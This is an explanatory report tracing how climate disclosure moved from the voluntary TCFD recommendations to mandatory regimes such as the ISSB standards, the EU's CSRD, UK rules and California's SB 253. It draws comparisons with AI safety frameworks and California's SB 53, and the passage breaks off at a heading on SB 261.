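# From voluntary climate disclosure to mandatory reporting, and what it shows about AI safety frameworks

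## What climate disclosure and AI safety frameworks are

In climate disclosure, companies publish information about their greenhouse gas emissions and how climate change could affect their business. The best-known template is the set of voluntary recommendations that the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) published in June 2017. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of national financial authorities, had set up the task force in December 2015 with 32 members from industry and Michael Bloomberg as chair, according to the board's *Task Force publishes recommendations on climate-related financial disclosures* (2017). Governments later based binding rules on the TCFD's recommendations.

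An AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic published the first framework that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, and the European Union has a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to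 show that they comply with its AI Act.

Climate reporting began moving from voluntary practice to legal duty several years before AI safety frameworks did, and it has gone further. Lawmakers have already reduced some of the duties, and courts have blocked others. Which of those steps has AI regulation repeated? And do the results of climate reporting apply to AI, given that a tonne of carbon dioxide is much easier to measure than a model's ability to help someone build a weapon?

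### What a disclosure rule does

A disclosure rule requires a company to publish information but leaves it free to decide how to act. A cement maker under a carbon tax pays for every tonne it emits, and under an emissions limit it has to stay below a ceiling. Under a disclosure rule, it has to publish the number of tonnes but may lawfully emit more the following year. EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), the general part of the EU's sustainability reporting standards, says that the standards "do not mandate behaviour" beyond the reporting itself. EFRAG is the advisory body that drafts the standards for the European Commission.

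Any pressure on the cement maker to change course therefore has to come from people who read its report, and in climate policy those readers are mostly investors. *Mandatory Corporate Climate Disclosures*, by the Oxford scholars Armour, Enriques and Wetzer (2021), describes how they expect this to work. When a company reports that its factories stand on a flood plain, or that its refineries will lose their market as the economy moves off oil, investors pay less for its shares. Raising capital then costs the company more and its cleaner rivals less, and over time investment shifts to those rivals. They regard this as a second-best policy. A price on emissions would discourage them directly, but the average carbon price worldwide was about 3 dollars a ton when they wrote, against the 40 to 80 dollars or more that studies called for, and they saw little political prospect of closing the gap.

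Investors have less financial reason to care about a company's emissions than about its flood risk. Flooding threatens the company's own profits, while emissions mostly harm other people and cost the emitter nothing until a government taxes them. Armour and colleagues' argument therefore depends on two kinds of investor: index funds, which own shares across the whole market and lose money when one company damages the rest, and funds whose clients will accept a lower return in exchange for lower emissions.

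SB 53 is mostly a law of the same type. An analysis for the California Assembly described it as a very light-touch bill that relies on transparency for safety and accountability. Unlike a pure disclosure rule, however, it also requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published, and the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to 1 million dollars for each violation. The developer still writes its own commitments, within a list of topics set by the law. The European climate standards have no similar requirement, so a company that misses an emissions target it announced breaks no reporting rule if it reports on the target honestly.

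### Why governments make disclosure mandatory

Most of what an investor needs to judge a company's climate risk can only come from the company, as Armour and colleagues point out. Outsiders can learn some things without its help. Satellite images can show whether a power plant has enough cool water nearby, but not what oil price an energy company assumed when it approved a new field, or how much its operations emit.

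Companies that publish voluntarily can choose what to include, so they can make themselves look as green as possible. Embarrassment is only part of the reason they withhold information. Investors judge each company partly by comparing it with similar ones, so a report from one cement maker helps them value all the others, while the company that wrote it bears the whole cost. Each company would therefore rather let the others go first. A detailed report may also reveal a company's strategy to competitors. That is a loss to the company but not to society, because the competitors gain what it loses.

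A standard objection among economists is that companies will disclose without any law, because investors will assume the worst of a company that stays silent. They call this unravelling. Suppose three companies face climate losses of 1, 5 and 9 dollars a share, and investors know the three figures but not which company has which. If none of them disclose, investors mark each down by the average, 5 dollars a share. The company with the 1-dollar loss can avoid 4 dollars of that markdown by publishing its figure, so it does. Investors then mark the other two down by their average, 7 dollars, which gives the 5-dollar company a reason to publish too. Investors can then infer that the last company has the 9-dollar loss, even if it stays silent.

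Armour and colleagues reply that the process stops early when a company has another reason to stay silent. If publishing also cost each company in the example 3 dollars a share because of what competitors would learn, the 1-dollar company would still publish, since losing 4 dollars in total is better than a markdown of 5. The 5-dollar company would stay silent, because it would lose 8 dollars by publishing and only 7 by staying silent. The 9-dollar company, the one investors most need to hear from, would also stay silent and take the same markdown of 7. The process can also stop early when investors doubt that a silent company has the information, since they then have no grounds for assuming the worst.

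There is some evidence that companies did shelter in this way. Britain made its listed companies report their emissions from 2013, when some already did so voluntarily. In a 2020 working paper that Armour and colleagues discuss, Patrick Bolton and Marcin Kacperczyk compared the companies that the rule forced to report with those that had reported before. When a company's first report showed significantly higher emissions than outsiders had estimated, its stock returns rose, meaning that investors demanded more for holding the share and the company's capital became more expensive. Across the first-time reporters as a group, returns and volatility fell, which suggests that investors were more certain about what they were buying. These results fit the theory, but emissions are about the easiest part of a climate report to quantify, and similar evidence about the vaguer parts would be more useful.

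The remaining argument for mandatory reporting is that it can make companies easier to compare, because a legal standard can set the format of a report as well as require one. When the Financial Stability Board proposed its task force in 2015, it cited an estimate of almost 400 disclosure schemes for climate or sustainability. A company could pick the scheme that suited it, and a reader with reports from two different schemes could not easily tell which company was worse off.

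The California Legislature gave similar reasons in the findings at the head of SB 53. It found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently and sufficiently, so reporting had to become mandatory and standardized. The findings omit the argument about share prices. They identify the government and the public as the people who need the information, and the act excludes any fall in the value of shares from the damage it counts as catastrophic. The case for AI reporting therefore cannot simply copy the climate one. It needs officials, researchers, customers or voters to act on the disclosures, as investors do in the climate case, but without the means of influence that a share price gives investors.

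Uncertainty about what a company knows is also a bigger problem in AI. A cement maker can work out its emissions from its fuel bills, but a developer that has never tested a model for a dangerous ability may honestly have nothing to report about it. A rule that only required developers to publish test results would give them a reason not to test.

### The basic terms

The GHG Protocol, a widely used set of accounting rules for greenhouse gases, divides a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as the diesel that a supermarket chain burns in its own lorries. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the energy the company buys, such as the electricity for the supermarket's refrigerators. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in the value chain, from suppliers to customers, such as those from the farms that produce the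 supermarket's milk. Scope 3 can be the largest of the three, and the company has the least control over it.

Materiality is the test of what belongs in a report. Under financial materiality, a matter belongs if it could affect the company's finances, and so its investors' decisions. Double materiality adds the company's effects on people and the environment, and EFRAG treats such an effect as reportable even if it never costs the company anything. For example, a tannery's pollution of a river is financially material if the authorities might close the tannery because of it. If the pollution harms people who fish downstream but poses no financial risk to the company, it is reportable only under double materiality.

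Assurance is an outside accountant's or verifier's opinion on whether a report is right. For limited assurance, the accountant asks questions, looks for inconsistent figures, and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest a serious error. With the supermarket's lorries, that might mean comparing this year's fuel total with last year's. Reasonable assurance is closer to the audit of annual accounts. The accountant would check a sample of the fuel invoices and then state that the figure is fair.

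The California Legislature defines an AI safety framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk and the developer has to add protections. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR reviewed in December 2025, a model crosses the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI committed not to deploy such a model without sufficient safeguards.

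Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers use it as a rough stand-in for capability because a developer can estimate it before training starts. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that number. The count includes later training, so a model that starts at 9 × 10^25 operations and receives another 2 × 10^25 in fine-tuning exceeds the threshold.

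### The two paths side by side

The TCFD recommendations took some years to become legally binding. The European Commission incorporated them into non-binding guidelines (*New guidelines on reporting climate-related information*, 2019). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority then added them to its Listing Rules for accounting years beginning on or after 1 January 2021, so the first reports under those rules appeared in early 2022. The EU has since narrowed its main law in this field, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), cutting the number of entities it covers by more than 80 per cent (EY, 2026). The Commission adopted a revised set of the detailed standards a few months later (EFRAG, 2026).

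The sequence for AI is shorter. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The times in brackets below run from the first entry in each column.

| Date | Climate reporting | AI safety frameworks |
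|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | TCFD publishes its voluntary recommendations | |
| June 2019 | Commission issues non-binding EU guidelines (2 years) | |
| Early 2022 | First British reports under the Listing Rules (a little under 5 years) | |
| September 2023 | | Anthropic publishes the first framework |
| May 2024 | | Sixteen companies make commitments in Seoul (8 months) |
| September 2025 | | Governor signs SB 53 (2 years) |
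| January 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect (2 years 3 months) |
| March 2026 | Cuts to the CSRD enter into force (8 years 9 months) | |
| July 2026 | Commission adopts revised European standards (9 years) | |

On these dates, AI took about half as long as climate disclosure to go from the first voluntary document to a legal duty. The comparison somewhat favors AI, because it is quicker to write a law for a handful of companies that already do roughly what the law requires. The British rule covered companies across the whole economy, whereas SB 53 requires only developers with a model above the compute line and more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework. Most of these developers already had one.

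Climate law also predates the TCFD. Britain's emissions reporting duty dates from 2013, and a French law of 2015 told large listed companies to report their climate risks or explain why they had not, as Armour and colleagues note. The British Listing Rule also let companies explain instead of reporting, so calling those first reports "binding" overstates the obligation. SB 53 does not give developers that choice, although it lets them redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. SB 53 had been in force for less than three months when the European cuts took effect.

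## From the TCFD recommendations to the ISSB standards

### Why financial regulators wanted a template

The TCFD grew out of a worry about banks and markets. Mark Carney, then Governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), explained it in a September 2015 speech at Lloyd's of London, which Armour and colleagues cite. He called the problem a "tragedy of the horizon". Most of the damage from climate change will come after the people who now run companies, central banks and governments leave their posts, so they have little reason to deal with it in time.

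The financial system could be in danger if investors change their minds suddenly. Suppose banks have lent heavily to coal companies, and everyone values the mines as if they had thirty years left. If governments then agree on a steep carbon tax, the mines could lose half their value within weeks, and the banks would all try to sell their loans at once. If the coal companies had published for years how such a tax would affect them, the banks could have cut their lending gradually. Armour and colleagues call this transition risk, because it comes from the economy's move to lower emissions. The other main kind of climate risk is physical risk, which comes from floods, heat or drought.

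The FSB has no legal power over companies, so it asked people from industry to write a template that companies would want to use. The task force's members came from banks, insurers, asset managers, pension funds, industrial companies, accounting firms and credit rating agencies. The people who would write climate reports therefore negotiated the contents with the people who would read them. Outside readers had no formal role when AI developers wrote their first safety frameworks.

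### The four pillars and eleven disclosures

The 2017 recommendations consist of eleven disclosures under four headings, which the TCFD called pillars.

| Pillar | What the company should disclose |
|---|---|
| Governance | How the board oversees climate risks and opportunities; what role management has in assessing and managing them |
| Strategy | Which risks and opportunities the company sees over the short, medium and long term; how they affect its business and financial planning; how well its strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios, including one with warming of 2°C or less |
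| Risk management | How the company identifies and assesses climate risks; how it manages them; how this fits into its risk management as a whole |
| Metrics and targets | Which metrics it uses; its Scope 1 and 2 emissions and, if appropriate, Scope 3; its targets and its progress towards them |

Only the last row clearly calls for figures. A company can satisfy the governance row with two paragraphs about a board committee, and an outsider will struggle to tell from them whether the committee ever changed a decision.

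Scenario analysis, the last item under strategy, is probably the least familiar. The company picks two or more possible futures and works out how its business would do in each, without having to say which is more likely. For example, a power company might have a gas plant that each year emits 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and earns a profit of $60 million. In one scenario, governments hold warming below 2°C with a carbon price of $100 a tonne, so the plant owes $100 million a year. If the company can pass 70 per cent of that on to its customers, it bears the other $30 million and its profit halves. In another scenario, there is no carbon price, but hotter summers make the river too warm to cool the plant for 20 days a year, which cuts the company's profit by about $3 million. The company would then report how it would respond, perhaps by closing the plant ten years early in the first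 scenario and building a cooling tower in the second.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and the TCFD left most of those to the company. At a carbon price of $30 a tonne instead of $100, the same plant would lose only $9 million of profit. Two companies with identical plants could therefore report profits of $30 million and $51 million, and each could describe its scenario as a low-carbon future. Partly for this reason, Armour and colleagues wanted governments to go beyond the TCFD and set standard scenarios for every company to test itself against. They also wanted companies to publish raw data about individual assets, which would let investors run the tests themselves.

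### How many companies used the template

Any organization could declare support for the TCFD, and several thousand did. By October 2023, 97 of the world's 100 largest companies had declared support or were reporting in line with the TCFD, according to Accounting Today's *As TCFD winds down, more companies are making climate disclosures*. Declaring support did not oblige a company to disclose anything in particular, and researchers have questioned how informative the supporters' reports were.

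The TCFD's annual status reports are a better guide because they record how many of the eleven disclosures companies had made. In the last report, the TCFD (2023) found that 58 per cent of companies had made at least five for the 2022 financial year, up from 18 per cent for 2020. Only 4 per cent had made all eleven. Manifest's *TCFD Climate Disclosures* (2023) reported that the average company made 5.3 disclosures, up from 3.2 two years earlier.

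That is about one more disclosure per company each year. At that pace, the average company would have reached all eleven in 2027 or 2028, but the pace would probably have slowed, because companies had started with the easier items. The biggest gains between 2020 and 2022 were in describing climate risks or opportunities (up 26 percentage points), board oversight (25 points) and targets (24 points). The TCFD asked its successor to keep working on resilience under different scenarios, which takes much more analysis than those items do.

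The TCFD sampled listed companies, so its results don't cover private ones. For the 2022 report it reviewed 1,400 companies in eight industries and five regions, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Corporate climate disclosures triple, led by banks, new TCFD report says* (2022). Accounts of the 2023 sample differ. edie's *TCFD* gives more than 1,000 listed companies, while *TCFD 2023 Final Status Report and Next Steps* gives over 3,100 in eight sectors. Large investors found the lack of information most difficult with private companies. When the TCFD surveyed investors in 2022, 84 per cent of pension funds and other asset owners named information on their private investments as a difficulty, and 62 per cent of asset managers had trouble even with public companies.

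The share of companies making at least five disclosures then seemed to fall. The IFRS Foundation's *Progress on Corporate Climate-related Disclosures* (2024) took over the series for the 2023 financial year. According to Morrison's summary in *Climate Disclosure Update* (2024), 82 per cent of companies made at least one of the eleven disclosures, 44 per cent made at least five and between 2 and 3 per cent made all of them. The apparent fall may reflect the new sample rather than less disclosure. The sample of 3,814 companies was larger than any before it and probably included more small companies, which tend to report less. Very few companies in either sample made all eleven disclosures.

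These figures also overstate the success of voluntary reporting. By the 2022 financial year, the British Listing Rules already covered companies on the London market, and other governments had announced or adopted their own rules. Some of the growth since 2020 came from companies that had a legal duty to report or expected one. Even with this legal pressure, hardly any company was following the whole TCFD template six years after its publication.

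### The handover to the ISSB

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) is part of the IFRS Foundation, a private nonprofit whose accounting standards are used by companies in most of the world outside the United States. The foundation launched the ISSB at the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021. The new board took over existing organizations and standards, including the Climate Disclosure Standards Board and the industry standards of the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB).

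TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026) credits much of the ISSB's success to this background. Investors already trusted the foundation, companies already knew the material, and governments could adopt the standards without seeming to side with Washington or Brussels. AI safety frameworks have no comparable body behind them.

The ISSB published two drafts in March 2022 and took comments until the end of July. It had hoped to finish that year, but issued the final standards in June 2023. IFRS S1 contains the general rules for reporting any sustainability risk or opportunity that could affect a company's prospects, and IFRS S2 contains the rules for climate. Both follow the TCFD's four-pillar structure, and both apply to accounting years beginning on or after 1 January 2024 wherever a government has adopted them by then.

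A month later the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of the world's stock market regulators, endorsed the standards and asked its members to adopt them. The members come from 130 jurisdictions and regulate more than 95 per cent of the world's financial markets, according to Linklaters' *Countries adopting ISSB standards*. The endorsement was not binding, but it meant that a regulator in Malaysia, for example, could adopt the standards knowing that its counterparts elsewhere had approved them, without first having to judge their quality itself.

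The TCFD then closed, publishing its sixth and final status report on 12 October 2023. The FSB described the ISSB standards as the culmination of the task force's work. The FSB (2023) asked the ISSB to take over tracking how many companies were reporting, starting in 2024.

### What IFRS S2 added to the template

A company that had followed all eleven TCFD recommendations would recognize most of IFRS S2, but it would have to report in more detail. The TCFD briefly described what a good report covers. An accounting standard has to be precise enough for a company to know whether it has complied, and for an auditor to check. Clarity AI's *Changing tides?* (2022) identified this extra detail as the main difference between the draft standards and the TCFD's guidance.

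The change to Scope 3 reporting has the largest practical effect. The TCFD had recommended that companies report these emissions "if appropriate", while S2 requires companies to report them wherever the information is material. The supermarket chain in the earlier example therefore has to include emissions from the dairy farms. Many farms have never measured their emissions, so the chain has to estimate them for hundreds of suppliers, often from industry averages. The Scope 3 rule matters even more for a bank, because its own offices emit little compared with the businesses it finances.

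S2 also requires companies to report metrics typical of their industry, and refers them to guidance drawn from the SASB standards. This is meant to let investors compare one electricity generator with another, using measures that would make little sense for a meat producer. The standard also requires more detail about plans. Mondaq's *International Sustainability And Climate Standards* notes that a company with an emissions target must explain how far it intends to use offsets, which are payments for emission cuts elsewhere. This matters because a company that plans to rebuild its factories can make the same net-zero promise as one that plans to pay for tree planting.

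The ISSB is still revising the SASB industry standards, partly because of AI. In July 2026, its staff advised further work on the standards for technology and communications companies, citing the challenges of AI, new rules on data and the sector's need for reliable energy, water and minerals, according to S&P Global's *August 2026* (2026). The standards cover only what could affect a company's financial performance. A data center operator might therefore have to tell investors how much water it uses, but an AI developer would have to disclose that its model could help someone make a weapon only if this threatened the developer's finances.

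IFRS S1 uses financial materiality, and its test covers information that a company omits, misstates or obscures. The company must also publish its sustainability report at the same time as its accounts and for the same period. Under the voluntary system, many companies published a separate sustainability report months after their accounts, when most investors had stopped looking at that year's results.

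The ISSB softened the extra demands with reliefs, which are temporary exemptions for companies new to the standards. A company can wait until its second year to report Scope 3 and any sustainability topic other than climate. Other allowances are permanent. For example, a company can scale its scenario analysis to its skills and resources, so a small manufacturer may describe two futures in words where an oil company would be expected to model them in detail. This seems sensible, but companies still choose their own scenarios, so S2 does not fully solve the problem of the two identical gas plants.

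In December 2025 the ISSB amended the emissions rules to make them simpler and more flexible, Global ELR reported. One change lets banks and other financial companies limit a large part of their Scope 3 reporting to the emissions of the businesses they lend to and invest in. They can leave out emissions linked to derivatives, which had no settled calculation method. The ISSB made this concession less than two years after the standards took effect, before most governments had begun to enforce them.

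### How a private standard becomes law

The ISSB's standards become binding when a government or regulator writes them into its own rules, since the ISSB cannot order any company to report. This usually takes two decisions. First, a national standard-setter decides on the text, either by accepting the ISSB's wording or by issuing a local version. Then a securities regulator or legislature decides which companies must use it, from what date, and what happens if they don't.

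Nigeria adopted the ISSB standards with no local changes or extra reliefs. Oyerinde and Olatubosun explain in *Nigeria* that investors can therefore compare a Nigerian report directly with one from any other country that did the same. They also point out that a bank in Lagos has to meet the same standard as a bank in London or Sydney with much less data to draw on. Four Nigerian companies published reports under the new standards as early as the 2023 financial year. In February 2026, however, the country's Financial Reporting Council moved the mandatory start date from 2027 to 2028.

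Most countries adopting the ISSB standards have made changes. Japan split IFRS S1 into two standards, according to S&P Global's *May 2026* (2026). Jordan made only the climate parts mandatory, and Australia removed the references to industry metrics from its version. Mexico kept the text but added a requirement for outside assurance. China made the largest change by adopting double materiality, which the ISSB had deliberately left out. The IFRS Foundation accepts local standards as "functionally aligned" if they give investors the same information, but this becomes harder to judge as small changes accumulate.

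Each change also makes an international standard less useful to companies. A company with subsidiaries in several countries would like to write one report and file it everywhere. XBRL International's *ISSB passporting and growing global adoption* (2026) reports that the ISSB's chair, Emmanuel Faber, announced work in May 2026 on "passporting", under which one country would accept a report that a foreign company had prepared for another country. Passporting can work only if the two countries' rules are similar enough for a regulator to trust the foreign report.

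Counts of the jurisdictions adopting the standards vary. Legal 500's *The UK's New ISSB-based Sustainability Reporting Rules For Listed Companies* (2026) gives the IFRS Foundation's latest total, as of 24 September 2026, as 37 jurisdictions that have adopted the standards or are moving to do so. That is only one more than the 36 that the IFRS Foundation (2025) announced in June 2025. In May 2026, Faber gave a figure of 42, which covered jurisdictions that were adopting the standards or had committed to use them. The counts probably differ in how they treat commitments and unfinished rules.

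The total number of countries that have adopted the standards or are preparing to can stay flat even as countries make progress, because a country is already in the total when it finishes its rules. S&P Global, which counts the two groups separately, reports that the number of jurisdictions that had adopted the standards rose from 28 in April 2026 to 35 in July, with another 11 planning to.

These totals don't show how many companies have to report, because S&P Global counts a jurisdiction as an adopter whether its rules are mandatory or voluntary. Brazil had planned to make its listed companies report from the 2026 financial year, but in June 2026 its securities regulator gave them the option of explaining why they don't report. Brazil could do this and remain on the list. In July, South Korea expanded its requirement, which starts in 2028, by lowering the asset threshold for listed companies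 from 30 trillion won to 10 trillion. The list also has large gaps, since no federal rule in the United States requires reports under the ISSB standards and the EU has its own standards under the CSRD.

### The British case

Britain has gone through every stage of this process. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) first applied its TCFD-based Listing Rules only to companies with a premium listing, the category with the strictest requirements. In 2021 it extended them to companies with other listed shares. Under these rules, listed companies could either report or explain why they had not, an approach known as "comply or explain". The government then used the Companies Act to apply a similar duty to large private companies.

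Replacing the TCFD recommendations with the ISSB standards took three years from June 2023, when the ISSB issued them. The UK government consulted on British versions in June 2025, and a technical committee and a policy committee examined possible changes. On 25 February 2026 the government published the UK Sustainability Reporting Standards, UK SRS S1 and S2, according to S&P Global's *March 2026 — European Commission proposes EU Taxonomy revisions* (2026). The standards were voluntary at that point, so any company could use all or part of them, and companies that chose to do so could leave out Scope 3 emissions and non-climate topics indefinitely.

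The government had also removed the dates from the reliefs. In a letter to the FCA, the Department for Business and Trade explained that government regulations or FCA rules would determine when each relief applied. British officials thus separated what a good report contains from who has to write one and when. This lets the FCA delay a duty without anyone having to revise the standard.

The FCA opened its own consultation in January 2026 and proposed making the climate standard mandatory for most listed companies. For the first time, those companies would have been unable to omit a climate disclosure and explain why. The FCA dropped the proposal in its final rules, published on 30 September in *PS26/19* (2026), which let companies comply or explain across both standards.

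According to Legal 500, the FCA had heard that full disclosure was "not yet feasible for certain smaller issuers" and concluded that requiring it might be disproportionate for them. This is a good reason to exempt small companies, but a weaker one for giving the same freedom to the largest banks and oil companies on the London market, which have been producing TCFD reports since 2022. The FCA also cited concerns about British competitiveness, which probably better explain why it gave large companies that freedom too.

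The final rules are stricter than the proposal in one respect. The FCA had suggested that companies with only a secondary listing in London could refer readers to their home-country reporting. Some respondents objected that a company from a country with no reporting rules could then disclose nothing, and that British companies might downgrade their listings to avoid the rules. The FCA agreed to include companies with secondary listings, so the rules now cover about 570 issuers. A foreign company can still rely on its home report where that achieves the same result, but it has to explain any gaps.

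The new duties take effect in stages. Climate reporting without Scope 3 applies to accounting years beginning on or after 1 January 2027, so the first reports will appear in 2028. Scope 3 follows a year later, and the wider sustainability topics of UK SRS S1 a year after that. A company that leaves something out must summarize which requirements it has not met, explain why, and describe any steps it plans to take to meet them. It must also state whether anyone has independently checked its disclosures and whether it has published a plan for the transition to a low-carbon economy, although the FCA requires neither a check nor a plan.

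How much this achieves will depend on what the FCA accepts as an explanation. "Comply or explain" has a long history in British company regulation. The Financial Reporting Council, which oversees Britain's corporate governance code, said in March 2026 that departing from the code is not a failure if the company gives a thoughtful explanation. But investors can do little with a vague sentence about data still being under development. The FCA has drafted a technical note with examples of how companies should apply the principle, and it plans to say more about how it will supervise the rules in the second half of 2027.

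A British listed company will therefore have a longer and more exact list of disclosures in 2028 than it had in 2022, but it will still be able to omit items if it explains why. Until the government amends the Companies Act, large private companies will continue to report under rules modeled on the recommendations of the TCFD, which disbanded in 2023.

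## The climate reporting laws of the European Union and California

The EU adopted the CSRD in December 2022, about six months before the ISSB published its standards. California's governor signed SB 253 and SB 261 in October 2023, about four months after the standards were published. All three climate reporting laws cover private companies as well as listed ones. They differ most in how much say a company has over what it reports.

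### What the CSRD replaced

A 2014 EU directive required some companies, mainly listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, to report on sustainability. The reports covered the environment, employees, human rights and corruption. For each subject, a company had to describe its policies, their results and its main risks, and include the indicators relevant to its business. The EU set no binding standard for these reports. In 2019 the Commission supplemented the directive with climate guidelines based on the TCFD recommendations, but companies could ignore them.

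The Commission reviewed the 2014 rules in April 2021 and found that they were not working well. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2464* (2022), the CSRD's formal title, lists the faults. Many companies left out important information, including their full greenhouse gas emissions. Readers could not easily compare the reports or rely on them, and many of the companies they wanted to know about did not have to report. Companies also complained that investors and customers kept sending them separate requests for similar information.

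The CSRD's preamble names two main groups of readers. Investors want to know about the risks to their investments, and some also want to know how those investments affect people and the environment. Campaign groups and trade unions want to hold companies to account. The EU did not expect many citizens to read annual reports, but thought they might benefit indirectly, through financial advisers or campaign groups that did. The CSRD therefore has an official audience outside the financial markets, as SB 53 does for AI.

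Double materiality exists because of this second audience. The 2014 directive already required companies to report both how they affect the world and how the world affects them, but the Commission's review found that companies often misunderstood these two perspectives or applied them badly. Under the CSRD, a company has to consider each perspective separately and report anything that is material under either.

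### Which companies the CSRD covered at first

As first enacted, the CSRD applied to all large companies in the EU, whether or not they were listed, and to smaller listed companies except the smallest. EU accounting law treats a company as large if it exceeds two of three limits, which at the time were 250 employees, a turnover of €40 million and a balance sheet total of €20 million.

Suppose that the tannery in the earlier example belongs to one family, employs 400 people and sells €60 million of leather a year. It would have had no duties under the 2014 directive, because it is unlisted and has fewer than 500 employees. Under the CSRD it would have had to report like any other large company. Europe has many such businesses, so when the Commission proposed the CSRD in 2021, it expected about 50,000 companies to report, up from about 11,000 under the old rules.

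The CSRD also applied to companies from outside the EU. A foreign group had to report if its turnover in the EU was more than €150 million and it had a subsidiary or branch there above a certain size. The EU cannot easily force a parent company in another country to hand over information. If the parent refused, the European subsidiary had to publish what it had and state that the parent had not supplied the rest.

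A directive takes effect through national laws, which governments had until 6 July 2024 to pass. The EU staggered the start for companies. Those already reporting under the 2014 directive went first, publishing reports on the 2024 financial year in 2025. Other large companies were to follow a year later. Small listed companies were to start with the 2026 financial year, though they could opt out for another two years. Foreign groups were to start with the 2028 financial year and publish their first reports in 2029.

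Only the first group began on this timetable. The European Parliament (2025) voted on 3 April 2025 to change the later dates, and the EU has since exempted most of the companies that were still due to start.

### How a company chooses what to report under the ESRS

A CSRD report forms a separate section of the company's annual management report, so it appears with the accounts. It covers much of what the TCFD recommended, such as the board's role, the main risks and how well the business would withstand them. The CSRD also requires the company to describe the harm that it and its suppliers cause, and what it has done about that harm. The company must describe its plans to make its business compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C, and report on any dated targets it has set, including emission targets for 2030 and 2050 where appropriate. If managers' pay depends partly on sustainability,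 the company must disclose that too.

The detailed requirements are in the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which EFRAG drafted and the Commission adopted in July 2023. The first version had two general standards and ten on topics such as climate change, pollution, the company's own workforce and business conduct. Together they contained more than 1,000 data points, the individual figures and statements that a company might have to report.

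No company has to report all of them. Every company makes the general disclosures about its strategy and management, then uses a materiality assessment to determine which other requirements apply. The tannery would start by listing how it affects people and the environment, and how environmental and social problems could affect its finances. Its list might include the chromium it discharges into the river, its workers' exposure to chemicals, and the forest that ranchers clear for the cattle whose hides it buys.

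The tannery would then judge how severe each effect is, which under the ESRS depends on how grave and widespread the harm is and how hard it would be to put right. For an effect that has not happened yet, such as a leak from a waste pond, it would also consider how likely it is. On the financial side, it would consider both the size of a possible cost and the chance of having to pay it.

If the tannery decides that the chromium is a material problem, the pollution standard requires it to describe its policies, actions and targets on pollution, or state that it has none, and to report whichever of the standard's figures it considers material. If it decides that it has no material effect on biodiversity, it can leave out the biodiversity standard. The ESRS are stricter on climate change, because a company that considers it immaterial has to explain in detail how it reached that conclusion.

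The company decides how severe a problem must be to count as material. A second tannery on the same river could discharge the same amount of chromium, rate the harm as minor and publish nothing about it. The CSRD gives readers some protection against this by requiring the company to describe how it made its assessment and the outside assurer to examine that process as well as the reported figures. However, it is much easier for an assurer to check that the tannery followed its own method than to show that the tannery should have reached a different answer.

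Companies had other ways to leave information out. For the first three years, a company that could not get all the information it needed from its suppliers could instead explain what it had tried and how it planned to get the rest. Governments could also let companies withhold information about current negotiations or coming developments if publishing it would seriously harm their commercial position, as long as the report still gave a fair picture of the business and its effects.

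The CSRD requires limited assurance starting with a company's first report. It leaves penalties to national governments, which must make them "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" under EU accounting law. The same omission could therefore cost a company much more in one member state than in another.

### SB 253 and emissions figures

SB 253, the California Legislature's *Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act* (2023), is much simpler than the CSRD and IFRS S2 because it has no materiality test. A company above the revenue threshold has to report its emissions even if it believes neither investors nor anyone else will care about them. The act includes a finding that Californians have a right to know where carbon pollution comes from. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 253, later wrote SB 53.

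The act covers companies formed under US law that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue, wherever they earn it. A Texas retailer with $2 billion in sales and a few shops in San Diego therefore has to report the emissions of its whole business. A German carmaker does not have to report, but its American subsidiary does if it meets the same tests. The state regulator took its definition of doing business in California from the state's tax code, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CARB Adopts Initial Climate Disclosure Reporting Regulations*.

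Companies must report Scope 1 and 2 emissions every year from 2026 and Scope 3 emissions from 2027, following the GHG Protocol. Their Scope 1 and 2 reports need limited assurance from the first year and reasonable assurance from 2030, when their Scope 3 reports will also need limited assurance. The maximum penalty is $500,000 a year, or 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter a company with a strong reason to keep its emissions secret.

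California's legislature set more lenient rules for Scope 3 emissions because companies must rely on data from others to report them. Companies can use industry averages, and they face no penalty for a wrong figure if they had a reasonable basis for it and disclosed it in good faith. Until 2030, the state can penalize a company over Scope 3 only for failing to file.

The act also requires a website where anyone can look up a company's emissions and compare them across several years. A campaigner could use it to compare two retailers without searching through two long annual reports. The state must also commission an academic study that considers the disclosures in light of California's climate goals.

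### SB 261 and climate risk reports

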